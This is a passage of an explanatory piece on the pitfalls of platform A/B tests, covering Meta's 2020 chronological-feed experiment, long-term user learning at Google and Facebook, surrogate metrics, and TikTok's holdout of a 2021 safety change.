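Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on how one defines untrustworthy content, though they found similar results with ratings from another company, NewsGuard. They also note that the two periods don't match exactly and that false claims may have surged around the election. If so, the measures' true effect was larger than the 24% reduction, because the supply of false claims was rising at the same time. By contrast, an earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found that the measure promoting credible news had minimal effects, although Bagchi and colleagues point out that the study's analysis of views covered only five prominent outlets.

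The ranked feed probably carried less untrustworthy content than the chronological one even without the emergency measures, since they would have had to cut such content in the ranked feed by more than 40.9% to reverse the result. A gap of 20% to 35% seems a reasonable guess. A more precise figure would need data that only Meta has.

### Is this a problem of validity?

Guess and colleagues replied that the emergency measures affect how far their result generalises, not its validity. Bagchi and colleagues consider the changed control condition a threat to validity as well. The two sides largely agree about what Meta did but differ on what the control group was supposed to represent. The experiment is a valid comparison between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook used in those three months, but a poor one for the ranking it uses in an ordinary month, which is what most readers wanted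 to know.

Platforms face the same ambiguity in any test that runs for more than a few days. How serious it is depends on whether a concurrent change affects both arms or only one. Suppose a chronological feed has 10 posts from untrustworthy sources in every 1,000, and a ranked feed has 6. Midway through the test, the platform makes one of two changes.

| Concurrent change | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Relative gap | Difference in posts |
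|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 40% | 4 |
| Delete half of these posts from the platform | 5 | 3 | 40% | 2 |
| Halve their exposure in ranked feeds only | 10 | 3 | 70% | 7 |

Because the deletion affects both arms equally, the test still compares the two feeds fairly, but on a platform with less untrustworthy content. The analyst has to decide whether the relative or the absolute gap is likely to hold elsewhere. The demotion affects only one arm, so the 70% figure combines the effects of ranking and an emergency measure, and the two effects can't be separated using the final averages.

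Many of the 2020 changes were one-sided, and they probably made the ranked feed look better than usual. Meta demoted untrustworthy news, which widened the ranked feed's advantage on that outcome. It also demoted posts that its systems judged likely to be hate speech, which probably narrowed the chronological feed's advantage on uncivil content.

The emergency measures' effect on the survey results is less clear. Participants on the chronological feed saw much more untrustworthy content than the control group, and the gap was probably larger than it would have been in a normal month. Their attitudes still didn't change measurably. If untrustworthy content were the only concern, the emergency measures would have made the test more likely to find an effect, so they can't explain why it found none.

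### Splitting the test by date

The researchers could reduce the problem without a new experiment by calculating the gap separately for each period, since random assignment holds on every day of the test. González-Bailón and colleagues treat 9 October to 10 December as a period of intense intervention, which splits the test into 15 days before, 63 days during and 13 days after. The emergency measures would matter little if the ranked feed had 41% less untrustworthy content in all three periods, but a great deal if the gap were 25% before and after the intervention period and 50% during it.

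The comparison would replace a guess about c and d with measurements, but it would have weaknesses. Each estimate would be less precise, users may have needed time to get used to a chronological feed, and the election changed what people posted. Meta also rolled back at least 34 of the 63 emergency measures, so up to 29 may have stayed in force during the last 13 days.

The surveys are harder to split, because people answer them only a few times. In the experiment behind *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), which ran on the same dates, the first survey after the election was open from 4 to 18 November, when the measures were at their peak. The last was open from 9 to 23 December, after Meta had withdrawn many of them.

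Alternatively, a platform can freeze the control by keeping a holdout group on the first day's ranking. This gives the comparison a fixed reference, but the ranking becomes outdated and the holdout users miss every improvement. To do this in November 2020, Meta would have had to exempt some people from measures against incitement to violence.

### Overlapping experiments

A platform's other tests also change the feed during an experiment. At the rate Sigerson and colleagues report for large platforms, between 2,500 and 25,000 new tests would start during a 91-day experiment. Successful changes become part of the default feed, so the control group sees a different feed at the end of the experiment than at the start.

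Experiments can usually run at the same time if each assigns users independently at random, because both arms of any one test then contain about the same share of users from every other test. A test of button colours, for example, affects the two arms of a feed test equally. Problems arise when one experiment's change can work in only one arm of the other.

Suppose the platform tests a new ranking formula while the chronological test is running. The formula lowers the number of untrustworthy posts in a ranked feed from 6 per 1,000 to 4, and it has no effect on the chronological feed, which has 10. With half of the control group on each formula, the control average is 5, so the chronological test finds 50% fewer untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. After the tests end, the platform will use one formula for everyone, and the true difference will be 40% with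 the old formula or 60% with the new one.

Analysts can fix this by reporting the two halves of the control group separately, as long as they know that the other test existed. It is safer to make the tests mutually exclusive, so that nobody is in both. But exclusive tests use up traffic, so a platform with thousands of tests can do this for only a few.

### Why a change log would help

Both repairs need a record of what changed, when, and for whom. Guess and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient method after seeing the results. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms register nothing about their algorithms, although a ranking change can alter a result as much as a change of method. They also warn that a company could in theory adjust its feed to improve its image while outsiders are studying it. They present no evidence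 that Meta did so in 2020, and the timeline suggests that the company was reacting to the election.

They call for consistent disclosure of major algorithm changes and think that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could help if properly enforced. A log useful to experimenters would give the start and end dates of each change, the share of users affected, and whether the change acts on the ranking or on the stock of posts. It would also include faults like the one that let through 3,100 posts. Meta's concern that bad actors could exploit the details is reasonable during an election, but much weaker four years later. Sharing the log with auditors immediately and publishing it after a delay would address most of that concern.

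Even a perfect log would give only the dates of the changes. González-Bailón and colleagues point out that with a full record, their analysis of the election would still have been descriptive, because Meta took the measures in response to events that also changed what people posted.

### The 2026 study from the same project

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, *Science Advances*, July 2026) reports an experiment from the 2020 project that removed untrustworthy sources' content from people's feeds for several months around the election. Exposure to this content fell by about 70% on both platforms. Attitudes and beliefs did not change measurably, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

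Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in a commentary on the university's website that the experiment covered nearly 16,000 users, half of them in the treatment group. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received almost 80% of the content from those sources. Rizoiu objects that the control group "was not experiencing everyday Facebook", because the emergency measures had already reduced the flow of falsehoods to everyone.

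This objection is weaker here than against the chronological test. The emergency measures applied to the ranked feeds of both groups, so they changed the setting but probably had little effect on the 70% reduction. They did leave less untrustworthy content for the treatment to remove. The treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. If the measures cut untrustworthy content by 24%, the treatment would have removed about four posts a day in a normal month. An effect undetectable at three posts a day would probably be hard to detect at four.

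Some of Rizoiu's other points matter more. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing falsehoods at least twice, so falsehoods from other sources stayed in the treatment group's feeds. Three posts a day for three months is also a small dose when people have formed their attitudes over decades.

Facebook has also changed since 2020, which limits how far the results of either experiment apply today. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention they tested is therefore "no longer possible" there, and that exposure to falsehoods could increase considerably. In 2020 a Facebook feed contained only advertisements and posts from the friends, Pages and groups that a user had chosen, so the chronological test compared two orderings of largely the same posts.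 Platforms have since added many posts from accounts that users do not follow, and turning off the recommender now removes these posts as well as reordering the rest.

### What a small chronological group can say about a rule for everyone

Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*, reported in September that the Australian government planned to make platforms let users set a chronological feed as their default. People who opted out would see only accounts they had chosen to follow. The communications minister, Annika Wells, argues that platforms have optimised their feeds for engagement rather than well-being (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). In the United States, Instagram introduced an opt-out for teenagers in December as the first part of a legal settlement by Meta (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm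 opt-out for US teens*).

Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, opposes the Australian plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that Mosseri told a press briefing in September that, on a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50%, satisfaction drops sharply, and companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed. Guess and colleagues also found that people spent substantially less time on both platforms, so the direction of the engagement claim is well supported. But "as much as" gives the largest fall rather than the average. Constantin also points out that the government regards heavy engagement as part of the harm. Satisfaction is therefore the more relevant measure, since reducing engagement is partly what the bill is for.

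How relevant such figures are to the law depends on which rule Australia adopts. The government's "My Feed, My Way" plan gives adults a choice. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* explains that the Greens, whose votes the government needs in the Senate, want a stricter rule requiring platforms to get explicit consent before ranking anyone's feed.

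Suppose half of all users would spend 30 fewer minutes a day on the platform with a chronological feed, and the other half would spend the same amount of time as before. A randomised test would show an average drop of 15 minutes, which is a fair forecast if a rule puts everybody on a chronological feed. If users could instead opt out of the ranked feed, those who did would mostly come from the second half, and the drop could be close to zero. If Mosseri's figure comes from people who switched by choice, it is weak evidence about everyone else.

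The people in a test may also differ from the population. In a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from feeds, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation took part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the United States. Guess and colleagues weighted their results to make the sample resemble the population on traits such as political leaning and days active, but weighting can't correct for whatever else makes someone agree to be studied.

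Participants also shared the platform with people on ranked feeds, which Iyer lists among the study's limits. Moving everyone to a chronological feed could either increase or reduce the spread of untrustworthy posts. Suppose people pass on a fixed fraction of the untrustworthy posts they see. By the original figures, such posts make up 1.69 times as large a share of a chronological feed as of a ranked one. If everyone switched and saw half as many posts in total, each person would see 1.69 × 0.5 = 0.85 times as many untrustworthy posts and pass on 15% fewer. If they saw only 20% fewer posts, the factor would be 1.69 × 0.8 = 1.35, and they would pass on 35% more. With the corrected gap of 22%, the second factor would be 1.03, or almost no change. A test with a few thousand chronological users can't measure these effects, because almost everything their friends pass on comes from a ranked feed.

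Creators would respond to a universal rule too, as publishers did to Facebook's 2018 change. Constantin blames the ranked feed for the large number of posts from brands, because brands learned from it to post often. But a feed sorted by time also favours whoever posted last, so that number might not fall.

Users in a test on one company's apps can also switch to rival apps. Iyer reports that people on the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Australia's rule would cover social media platforms in general, so people who dislike a chronological feed on Instagram would have less reason to leave for a rival, though they could turn ranking back on. The drop in time spent that Meta measured could therefore be larger than the drop under a law that also covers its competitors.

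Participants in the Meta test had also used ranked feeds for years before the researchers switched them off. If ranking had already shaped their political views, three months without it might not undo the effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an experiment by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues with 4,965 active US users of X in 2023. The algorithmic feed's effects on political views persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. If the same holds on other platforms, we can learn little from the Meta result about teenagers who have never had a ranked feed, and it is weak evidence that ranking has no effect on attitudes.

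Australia could get better evidence by having platforms offer the opt-out to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. As with the bedtime clips, dividing the average difference between the halves by the difference in the share who switched would estimate the effect on people who switch because of the offer. These are the people an opt-out would affect. For a rule that changes everybody's feed, the government would have to compare Australia with similar countries before and after the change, and Australia would provide only one observation of the rule's effect.

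## When effects take months to appear: Google search ads and Facebook notifications

The longer a test runs, the more likely engineers are to change the feed during it, as happened at Meta in 2020. Companies still run some tests for months or years because people take time to adapt to a change. User learning is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience with a product. In a novelty effect, people try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, so the measured difference shrinks. In a primacy effect, people who know the old version well need time to get used to the new one, so the difference grows. An effect can also last because the recommender has retrained on people's reactions, as may have happened after the sleep-reminder campaign, or because of user learning, as Google found with its search ads.

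### Learning to ignore ads

Google shows ads next to its search results and earns money when people click on them. An extra ad brings more clicks immediately, but if the ads are poor, people may learn to skip them all, which researchers call ads blindness. Good ads can make people more likely to click on ads in the future, which is called ads sightedness. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) introduced a way to measure both.

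Running the A/B test for longer did not work. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that learning often changes behaviour only slightly, while the immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. They found it "basically impossible" to remove those variations with a statistical model.

Suppose the old version gets 100 ad clicks per 1,000 searches, and a new version with an extra ad gets 110 from people seeing it for the first time. After several months on the new version, people are 10% less likely to click on any ad, so its clicks per 1,000 searches fall to 99. People click more in a holiday week, and the extra ad is worth more than usual.

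| Ad clicks per 1,000 searches | Ordinary week | Holiday week |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 120 |
| New version, seen for the first time | 110 | 144 |
| New version, after several months on it | 99 | 129.6 |
| Third row compared with the first (ordinary A/B test) | −1% | +8% |
| Third row compared with the second | −10% | −10% |

The ordinary comparison goes from −1% to +8%, although people have learned the same thing in both weeks. The last row isolates the effect of learning because both groups in it see the same ads.

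Google's first method for this comparison was the post-period. After several months, the team moved the treatment group back to the old version, so both groups saw the same thing again. Any remaining difference must come from what the treatment group had experienced during the test. In the example, the former treatment users would click 90 times per 1,000 searches in an ordinary week, and the control users 100 times. The team also compared the groups under identical conditions before the test to check that they started out alike.

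A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended. People probably also start to unlearn once they return to the old version, so the difference may fade while the team is measuring it. On a personalised feed, a post-period would pick up changes in the recommender's model of each user as well as changes in the users.

The second method, the cookie-cookie-day design, measures the learning as it happens. Google assigned people to groups using cookies, small files that identify a browser. One group of cookies gets the new version for the whole test. Each day, the team gives the new version, for that day only, to a fresh random group from a large pool that normally gets the old version. Comparing the two groups on the same day gives the last row of the table and keeps seasonal changes from distorting it.

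Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the speed was similar for all ten. In symbols,

learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where L is the eventual change and τ sets the speed. If L is −10% and τ is 30 days, the learned change is −3.7% after two weeks, −6.3% after a month and −9.5% after three months. An ordinary two-week test of the extra ad would end with 110 × 0.963 = 105.9 clicks, a gain of 5.9%, although the long-run effect is a loss of 1%.

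Cookies are an imperfect way to follow people for months. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, list unstable cookies among the problems that can create false long-term effects. Someone who clears their cookies mid-test looks like a new user, and people who keep theirs may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that ad quality reliably predicts the learned change, which would be odd if unstable cookies had caused it. This is a good argument that the learning is real, but cookie deletion could still make it look smaller, since people who clear their cookies can end up in the other group and bring their learned habits with them.

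Microsoft looked for user learning without a special experimental design. Its method subtracts the change in the control group's behaviour since the start from the change in the treatment group's, as described in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026). *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) reports that Microsoft tested many experiments for learning, measuring time from when each user first saw the change. If the learning was significant, the team usually recommended a longer test.

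Subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's change measures learning correctly only if the immediate effect stays constant. If the example's test began in an ordinary week and ended in the holiday week, the treatment group's clicks would rise from 110 to 129.6 and the control group's from 100 to 120. The difference between the two rises is −0.4, so there would appear to be almost no learning. The cookie-cookie-day comparison in the holiday week gives the correct answer, −14.4.

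### From learning curves to fewer ads

Google could not run a three-month study of every change, so it built a model that predicts learning from what a short test can measure. The main inputs were the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. For example, a two-week test might show a gain of 10% before any learning appears. If the model predicts that poorer ads will eventually make people 10% less likely to click, the forecast is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, a loss of 1%.

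The team had very few data points, because each one was a long study. Several studies also tested similar changes, so a model could seem accurate just because it was tested on changes like those in its training data. The team therefore chose simple models that people could interpret. These predicted the effects of many changes to the ads, but the effects of changes to the page's visual design were much harder to predict.

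Google used these results to give ad quality more weight in its auction in 2011, and to cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, but their summary gives no revenue figures. They acknowledge that experiments on users cannot show how advertisers respond. With half as many places, advertisers might bid more for each one. That would add to Google's revenue after a launch but would not appear as a difference between groups of users.

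### Facebook sends fewer notifications

People can also learn whether a notification is worth opening. Sigerson and colleagues, citing a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, report that Facebook ran a test for more than a year in which it sent one group only relevant notifications. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year that group was spending more time there than the control group.

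In an invented example, control users get 10 notifications a day and open 20% of them, which makes 2.0 visits. Treatment users get only the 3 most relevant notifications and at first open 40% of them, which makes 1.2 visits, 40% fewer than the control. Over the following months they learn that the notifications are usually interesting, and their opening rate rises to 70%. They now make 2.1 visits a day, 5% more than the control. A test that lasted a few weeks would have led Facebook to reject the change.

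Sigerson and colleagues do not report the size of either effect, the number of users or when the treatment group overtook the control. The case shows that an early loss can turn into a gain, but not how wrong a short test would have been. Companies are also more likely to publicise a surprising success than a test in which sending fewer notifications reduced use.

The reason for the reversal is also unclear from the summary. People may have come to trust the notifications, or fewer people may have turned them off. The two groups could also have affected each other. If treated users missed some of their friends' comments and replied less, their friends in the control group would have had less reason to visit, making the treatment look better than it was.

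### When the average leaves out the people who left

Users drop out during a long test, and an average over those who remain can be misleading. Suppose a streaming service puts 1,000 users in each arm and shows more ads to the treatment group.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users still active | 1,000 | 900 |
| Clicks per active user | 10 | 10.5 |
| Total clicks | 10,000 | 9,450 |
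| Clicks per user assigned | 10 | 9.45 |

Showing more ads can raise clicks per active user even if nobody clicks more. If each group has 900 people who would click 10.5 times and 100 who would click 5.5 times, the control group averages 10 clicks per person. If the extra ads drive away the 100 light clickers and everyone else behaves as before, clicks per active user rise by 5% to 10.5, while total clicks fall by 5.5%. Dividing by everyone assigned to each group avoids this error, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable but not the people who remain active.

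Counting everyone assigned corrects the average during the test, but people who leave also take their future clicks with them. Simionato and colleagues estimate the loss with the formula

change in lifetime value = Σₜ [m₁(t) × s₁(t) − m₀(t) × s₀(t)],

where m is clicks per active user on day t, s is the share of users still active, and 1 and 0 stand for treatment and control. The method has four steps.

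1. Group users by the day they entered the test.
2. For each number of days since entry, estimate m and s in each arm by combining all the entry groups, with more weight on the more precise estimates.
3. Fit an exponential curve to each of the four series and extend it beyond the end of the test.
4. Multiply clicks by the share still active, add up the results over time, and subtract the control total from the treatment total.

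To see why the time horizon matters, suppose control users click 10 times a month and none leave. Treatment users who stay click 11.5 times in the first month, 10.5 in the second and 10 after that, but only 98% are active in the first month, 94% in the second and 90% from the third on. The treatment group therefore averages 11.3, 9.9 and 9.0 clicks per assigned user in the first three months. Its three-month total is 30.1, slightly above the control group's 30, but in every later month it gets one click fewer per assigned user than the control group.

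Simionato and colleagues at Huawei tried the method on 14 days of click data from 41,768 users, with simulated effects added. In a scenario where ads briefly raised clicks but drove people away, the average effect in the first week was +0.32, the long-term effect per active user was +0.02, and the change in lifetime value was −0.70. In separate simulations, the confidence intervals for the learning curve were half as wide as those from the cookie-cookie-day method.

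The simulated departures followed an exponential curve, as the method assumes. Subscribers who can cancel only once a month would leave in steps, and two weeks of data might include none of those steps. In the separate simulations, where departures were milder, the average error in lifetime value was 0.66, nearly as large as the −0.70 in the ad scenario. The method may therefore be more useful as a warning about departures than as a precise forecast.

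### A test can favour the algorithm that ends up with fewer users

Even a test that counts departures correctly can pick the wrong algorithm, as Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows with a theoretical model. In each period one unit of new users arrives and some existing users leave for good. The chance that a user leaves is

(1 − q) × (1 − e),

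where q is the quality of that user's recommendations and e is a loyalty that the platform cannot see. When arrivals balance departures, the number of users stops changing and the platform is in a steady state.

Ma's example has two equally common kinds of new user. The old algorithm serves one kind well (q = 0.75) and the other badly (q = 0.25). In each kind, half the people are loyal (e = 0.75) and half are not (e = 0.25). A new algorithm raises the badly served users' quality to 0.4375 and lowers the well served users' quality to about 0.703. A test over one period then compares the algorithms on the users the platform has now. Working through the model gives these figures:

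| | Old algorithm, steady state | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users | 7.11 | 7.11 at the start | 6.86 |

The test shows better recommendations and fewer departures, but the platform eventually has 3.5% fewer users. The improvement shows up quickly because badly served users are always close to leaving. Well served, loyal users stay for a long time, so the damage from losing them sooner builds up slowly. Their average stay falls from 16 periods to about 13.5, which a one-period test cannot detect. In Ma's simulation, the number of users rises for two periods and stays above its original level until the seventh.

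In Ma's model, this kind of reversal happens only when the relative gain for the badly served group is more than nine times the relative loss for the well served group, which limits how common it could be. Ma also points out that the result is purely theoretical and that a platform whose algorithms change constantly may never reach a steady state.

### Nine years without ads

Facebook has run an experiment long enough for most of these slow effects to appear. Since 2013 it has kept 0.5% of its users in a holdout group that sees almost no ads. The company assigns users at random when they open an account, and they don't know which group they are in.

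*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used this holdout to find out whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In spring 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, asking each whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States. Each answer had a 2% chance of becoming a real offer, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers made real offers to 381 people, and 113 of them stopped using Facebook for the month and received the money.

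| Outcome | No-ads group | Ads group |
|---|---|---|
| Median value of a month on Facebook | $31.95 | $31.04 |
| Time spent in the week before the survey | – | 9.4% less than the no-ads group |

The $0.91 difference in value is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25 for people who see ads. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18, about 10% of the value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people in the ads group may spend less time on Facebook because the ads take them to other websites.

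The survey covered only people who were still using Facebook. Suppose 100 people value Facebook at $1, $2 and so on up to $100, so the median is $50.50. Ads lower everyone's value by $3, and the six people who valued Facebook least leave. The median among the 94 who remain is still $50.50, so a survey of them would find no difference, even though ads made every user worse off and drove six away.

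In slides for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that users leaving the two groups at different rates is not a concern, because both groups had used Facebook for similar lengths of time. This makes it less likely that ads gradually tire users. But if ads drove away the same proportion of new and long-standing users, the groups would still be similar in how long their members had used Facebook. Facebook could settle the question by counting how many of the accounts it assigned to each group were still active in 2022.

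Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta at the time, so an independent check is useful. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for some of them, cutting the number they saw by 82%. Their active time rose by only 6% over six weeks, the effect on overall engagement was still small after 19 weeks, and they valued Facebook no more than before. The sample was limited to people willing to install an extension on a desktop computer. Some dropped out, but at similar rates in all groups.

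For other users, the extension replaced targeted ads with ads meant for somebody else. In the long run their active time fell by 13%. The relevance of ads therefore mattered more than their number, which fits Google's finding that ad quality drives learning.

The effect of ads can build up more on other services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as they would have appeared in a one-month test. Audio ads are harder to skip than ads in a feed, which may explain part of the difference.

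The Facebook experiment shows little loss in value for existing users at the current level of advertising. It doesn't show the effect of many more ads, because no group saw that many. It also provides little evidence about a Facebook without ads for anyone, because the people in the holdout use a service that other people's ads pay for, and their friends spend less time on it than they would without ads.

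### Predicting the long run from the first week

Few decisions can wait nine years, so platforms use surrogates. A surrogate is a short-term measure that predicts a long-term outcome. One can also combine several into a surrogate index, which works in two stages. Analysts first use old data to learn the average long-term outcome h(S) of people whose short-term measures were S. They then calculate h(S) for everyone in the new test, and the estimated long-term effect is

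average of h(S) in the treatment group − average of h(S) in the control group.

Suppose people who open an app on 4 days of a week use it on 80 days of the next six months, and people who open it on 5 days use it on 100. If a new ranking raises the average from 4.0 to 4.1 days in the first week, the index predicts 2 extra days of use over six months.

This is valid only under strong assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that people with the same short-term measures have the same long-term outcomes on average, whichever version they got. The new version must therefore affect long-term outcomes only through what the analysts measured in the first week. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between short-term and long-term behaviour is the same in the old data as in the new test.

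A permanent change to a feed breaks the first assumption almost by definition, because the new ranking keeps affecting people after the test has ended. For example, two people may click equally often in the first week, one on good articles and the other on clickbait, but only the clickbait reader may later tire of the app.

In old data, a surrogate can also predict a long-term outcome without causing it. People with a lot of free time are active both this week and six months later, but a ranking change doesn't give them more free time. Sigerson and colleagues describe a further problem that arises when a team tries to raise the surrogate itself. If past tests linked activity on day 7 to activity on day 60, a team could send everybody a notification on day 7. This would raise activity that day without making anyone more likely to use the app on day 60.

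*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against both assumptions in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. If the assumptions held and the relationships were linear, treatment effects should develop over time in the same way as the control group's behaviour, but a joint test rejected this (p = 0.000023). For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, effects also developed differently in experiments with a similar early pattern than in the rest.

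They therefore predict a new experiment's long-term effect from the long-term effects of past experiments that started out similarly. The method uses the daily effects on days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. It made smaller errors than two simpler surrogate methods, but Hartog and colleagues did not compare it with the simplest forecast, that the early effect on a metric will last.

### How often the early result gets the direction wrong

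Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where 26 experts said that this plain forecast is hard to beat. The experts call it an autosurrogate, meaning the short-term effect on the long-term metric itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, a company that cares about daily users over six months looks at daily users in the first week. Most participants also thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers.

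In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. Effects often change in size, though. When Pinterest added notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later settled at 2.5%.

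The participants expected reversals mainly in three areas. One is changes to signals of content quality or relevance. Another is games that charge players so aggressively that revenue rises at first and then falls as people quit. The third is pricing on sites like Airbnb, where a room that does not sell early at a higher price may still sell later, after a short test has ended. Most of the documented reversals concern quality:

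| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Above the control after a year |
| Facebook removed ranking terms, chiefly those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content | Activity up on most measures after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout after three months |
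| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In each case, early results favored the worse version because short-term activity did not distinguish satisfaction from wasted effort or passing curiosity. Such misleading results are a large problem for recommenders, where changes to quality signals are a routine part of ranking, but a minor one for buttons and sign-up pages.

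The Netflix result covers only two months, while Facebook's reversals took up to a year or two to appear. The two-month result also includes data from the first two weeks, which makes the two decisions more likely to agree. Agreement can also be high simply because most changes have no detectable effect at either point, so the company would reject them both times.

Long tests are also a selective sample, because companies usually stop a test early if the result is very bad or very good. They therefore seldom learn whether a bad start would have turned into a gain. The Facebook notification test is one of the few recorded exceptions. The workshop's participants list the lack of systematic evidence on how effects develop as an open problem. Their view that reversals are rare deserves weight because they have seen many unpublished tests, but it rests largely on experience.

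Agreement between early and late results also doesn't rule out interference, which can distort the first and last weeks of a test in the same way.

### Making the early number more useful

Even when a test gets the sign of an effect right, a platform may need to know the effect's size to weigh it against the drawbacks. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its eventual size exponentially, a one-week test shows 1 − 2^(−7/30) = 15% of it and a two-week test shows 28%. A conversion factor learned from earlier tests could correct for this, but only if the new change behaves like the earlier ones. Participants warned that a factor learned from tests of notifications may be badly wrong for tests of ranking.

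The autosurrogate also fails where the long-term outcome has no short-term version. A one-week test cannot measure how many people use a service at least once a month, and few people book a trip in any given week. In such cases a platform needs other signals, and participants preferred simple ones because decision-makers stop trusting a complicated index when it moves and nobody can explain why.

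Most participants would rather learn surrogates from past experiments than from ordinary logs, because random assignment separates the effect of a change from how keen the users are. But chance differences between the groups can still mislead. Suppose a company runs 100 tests in which both groups get the same version. In some, the treatment group will by chance contain more keen users, who are more active both in the first week and two months later. Across the 100 tests, early "effects" will then seem to predict late ones, although there was no real effect in any test.

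One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and use the early effect in one half to predict the late effect in the other. The halves share any true effect but have independent noise, so the noise no longer creates a false relationship between early and late effects. This still requires many long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough of them.

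The participants agreed that even a few long experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate, and that no method replaces a well-run long-term test. They expect reversals mainly in changes to quality, pricing and heavy monetisation, so long tests make most sense there. The drawback is that some people go without a better version for months, or without protection if the change is a safety measure.

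## When the test itself puts users at risk: TikTok's withheld safety change

In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop feeds from showing users one sad or harmful video after another. It gave the change to 90% of its US users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version to measure the change's effect on engagement. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this in August 2026 from a confidential company document.

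### What Bloomberg reported

The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* summarises the report. TikTok's staff wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Businessweek asked the company about teenagers' safety. A court has sealed it, so outsiders know its contents mainly through journalists. TikTok called the comparison a backtest, meaning a test that uses a holdout, and ran it for up to a year.

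In *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (2026), Carville, who wrote the original story, quotes the document's explanation, in which staff described "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics.

On 25 January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, to the control group. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok's staff later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break the platform's rules, and that almost 10% broke the rules. They wrote that the company's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design".

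The claims about these tests rest on different kinds of evidence, and some come from New York's lawsuit against TikTok, which Claims Journal describes in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

| Claim | Basis | TikTok's position |
|---|---|---|
| Some users stay on the old version during tests | TikTok's own court filing | Confirms it |
| About 10% of US users went without the safety change for up to a year | Sealed document, as Bloomberg describes it | Calls the 2022 test routine and says it has since refined its testing |
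| Such tests made the app less safe for those users | New York's complaint | Denies it |
| Using the app contributed to Chase Nasca's death | His parents' lawsuit | Told Congress in 2023 that it did not believe the platform had caused any user's suicide |

The published accounts do not include the test's results, so nobody outside TikTok can say how much the change reduced harmful videos. People on the safer version probably still saw some. Even the full results would show only an average effect, not what one boy would have seen or done with the change.

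The average might also understate the protection because of shared-data bias, if the old algorithm was learning from the 90% of users who had the safer feed.

### Why platforms hold users back at all

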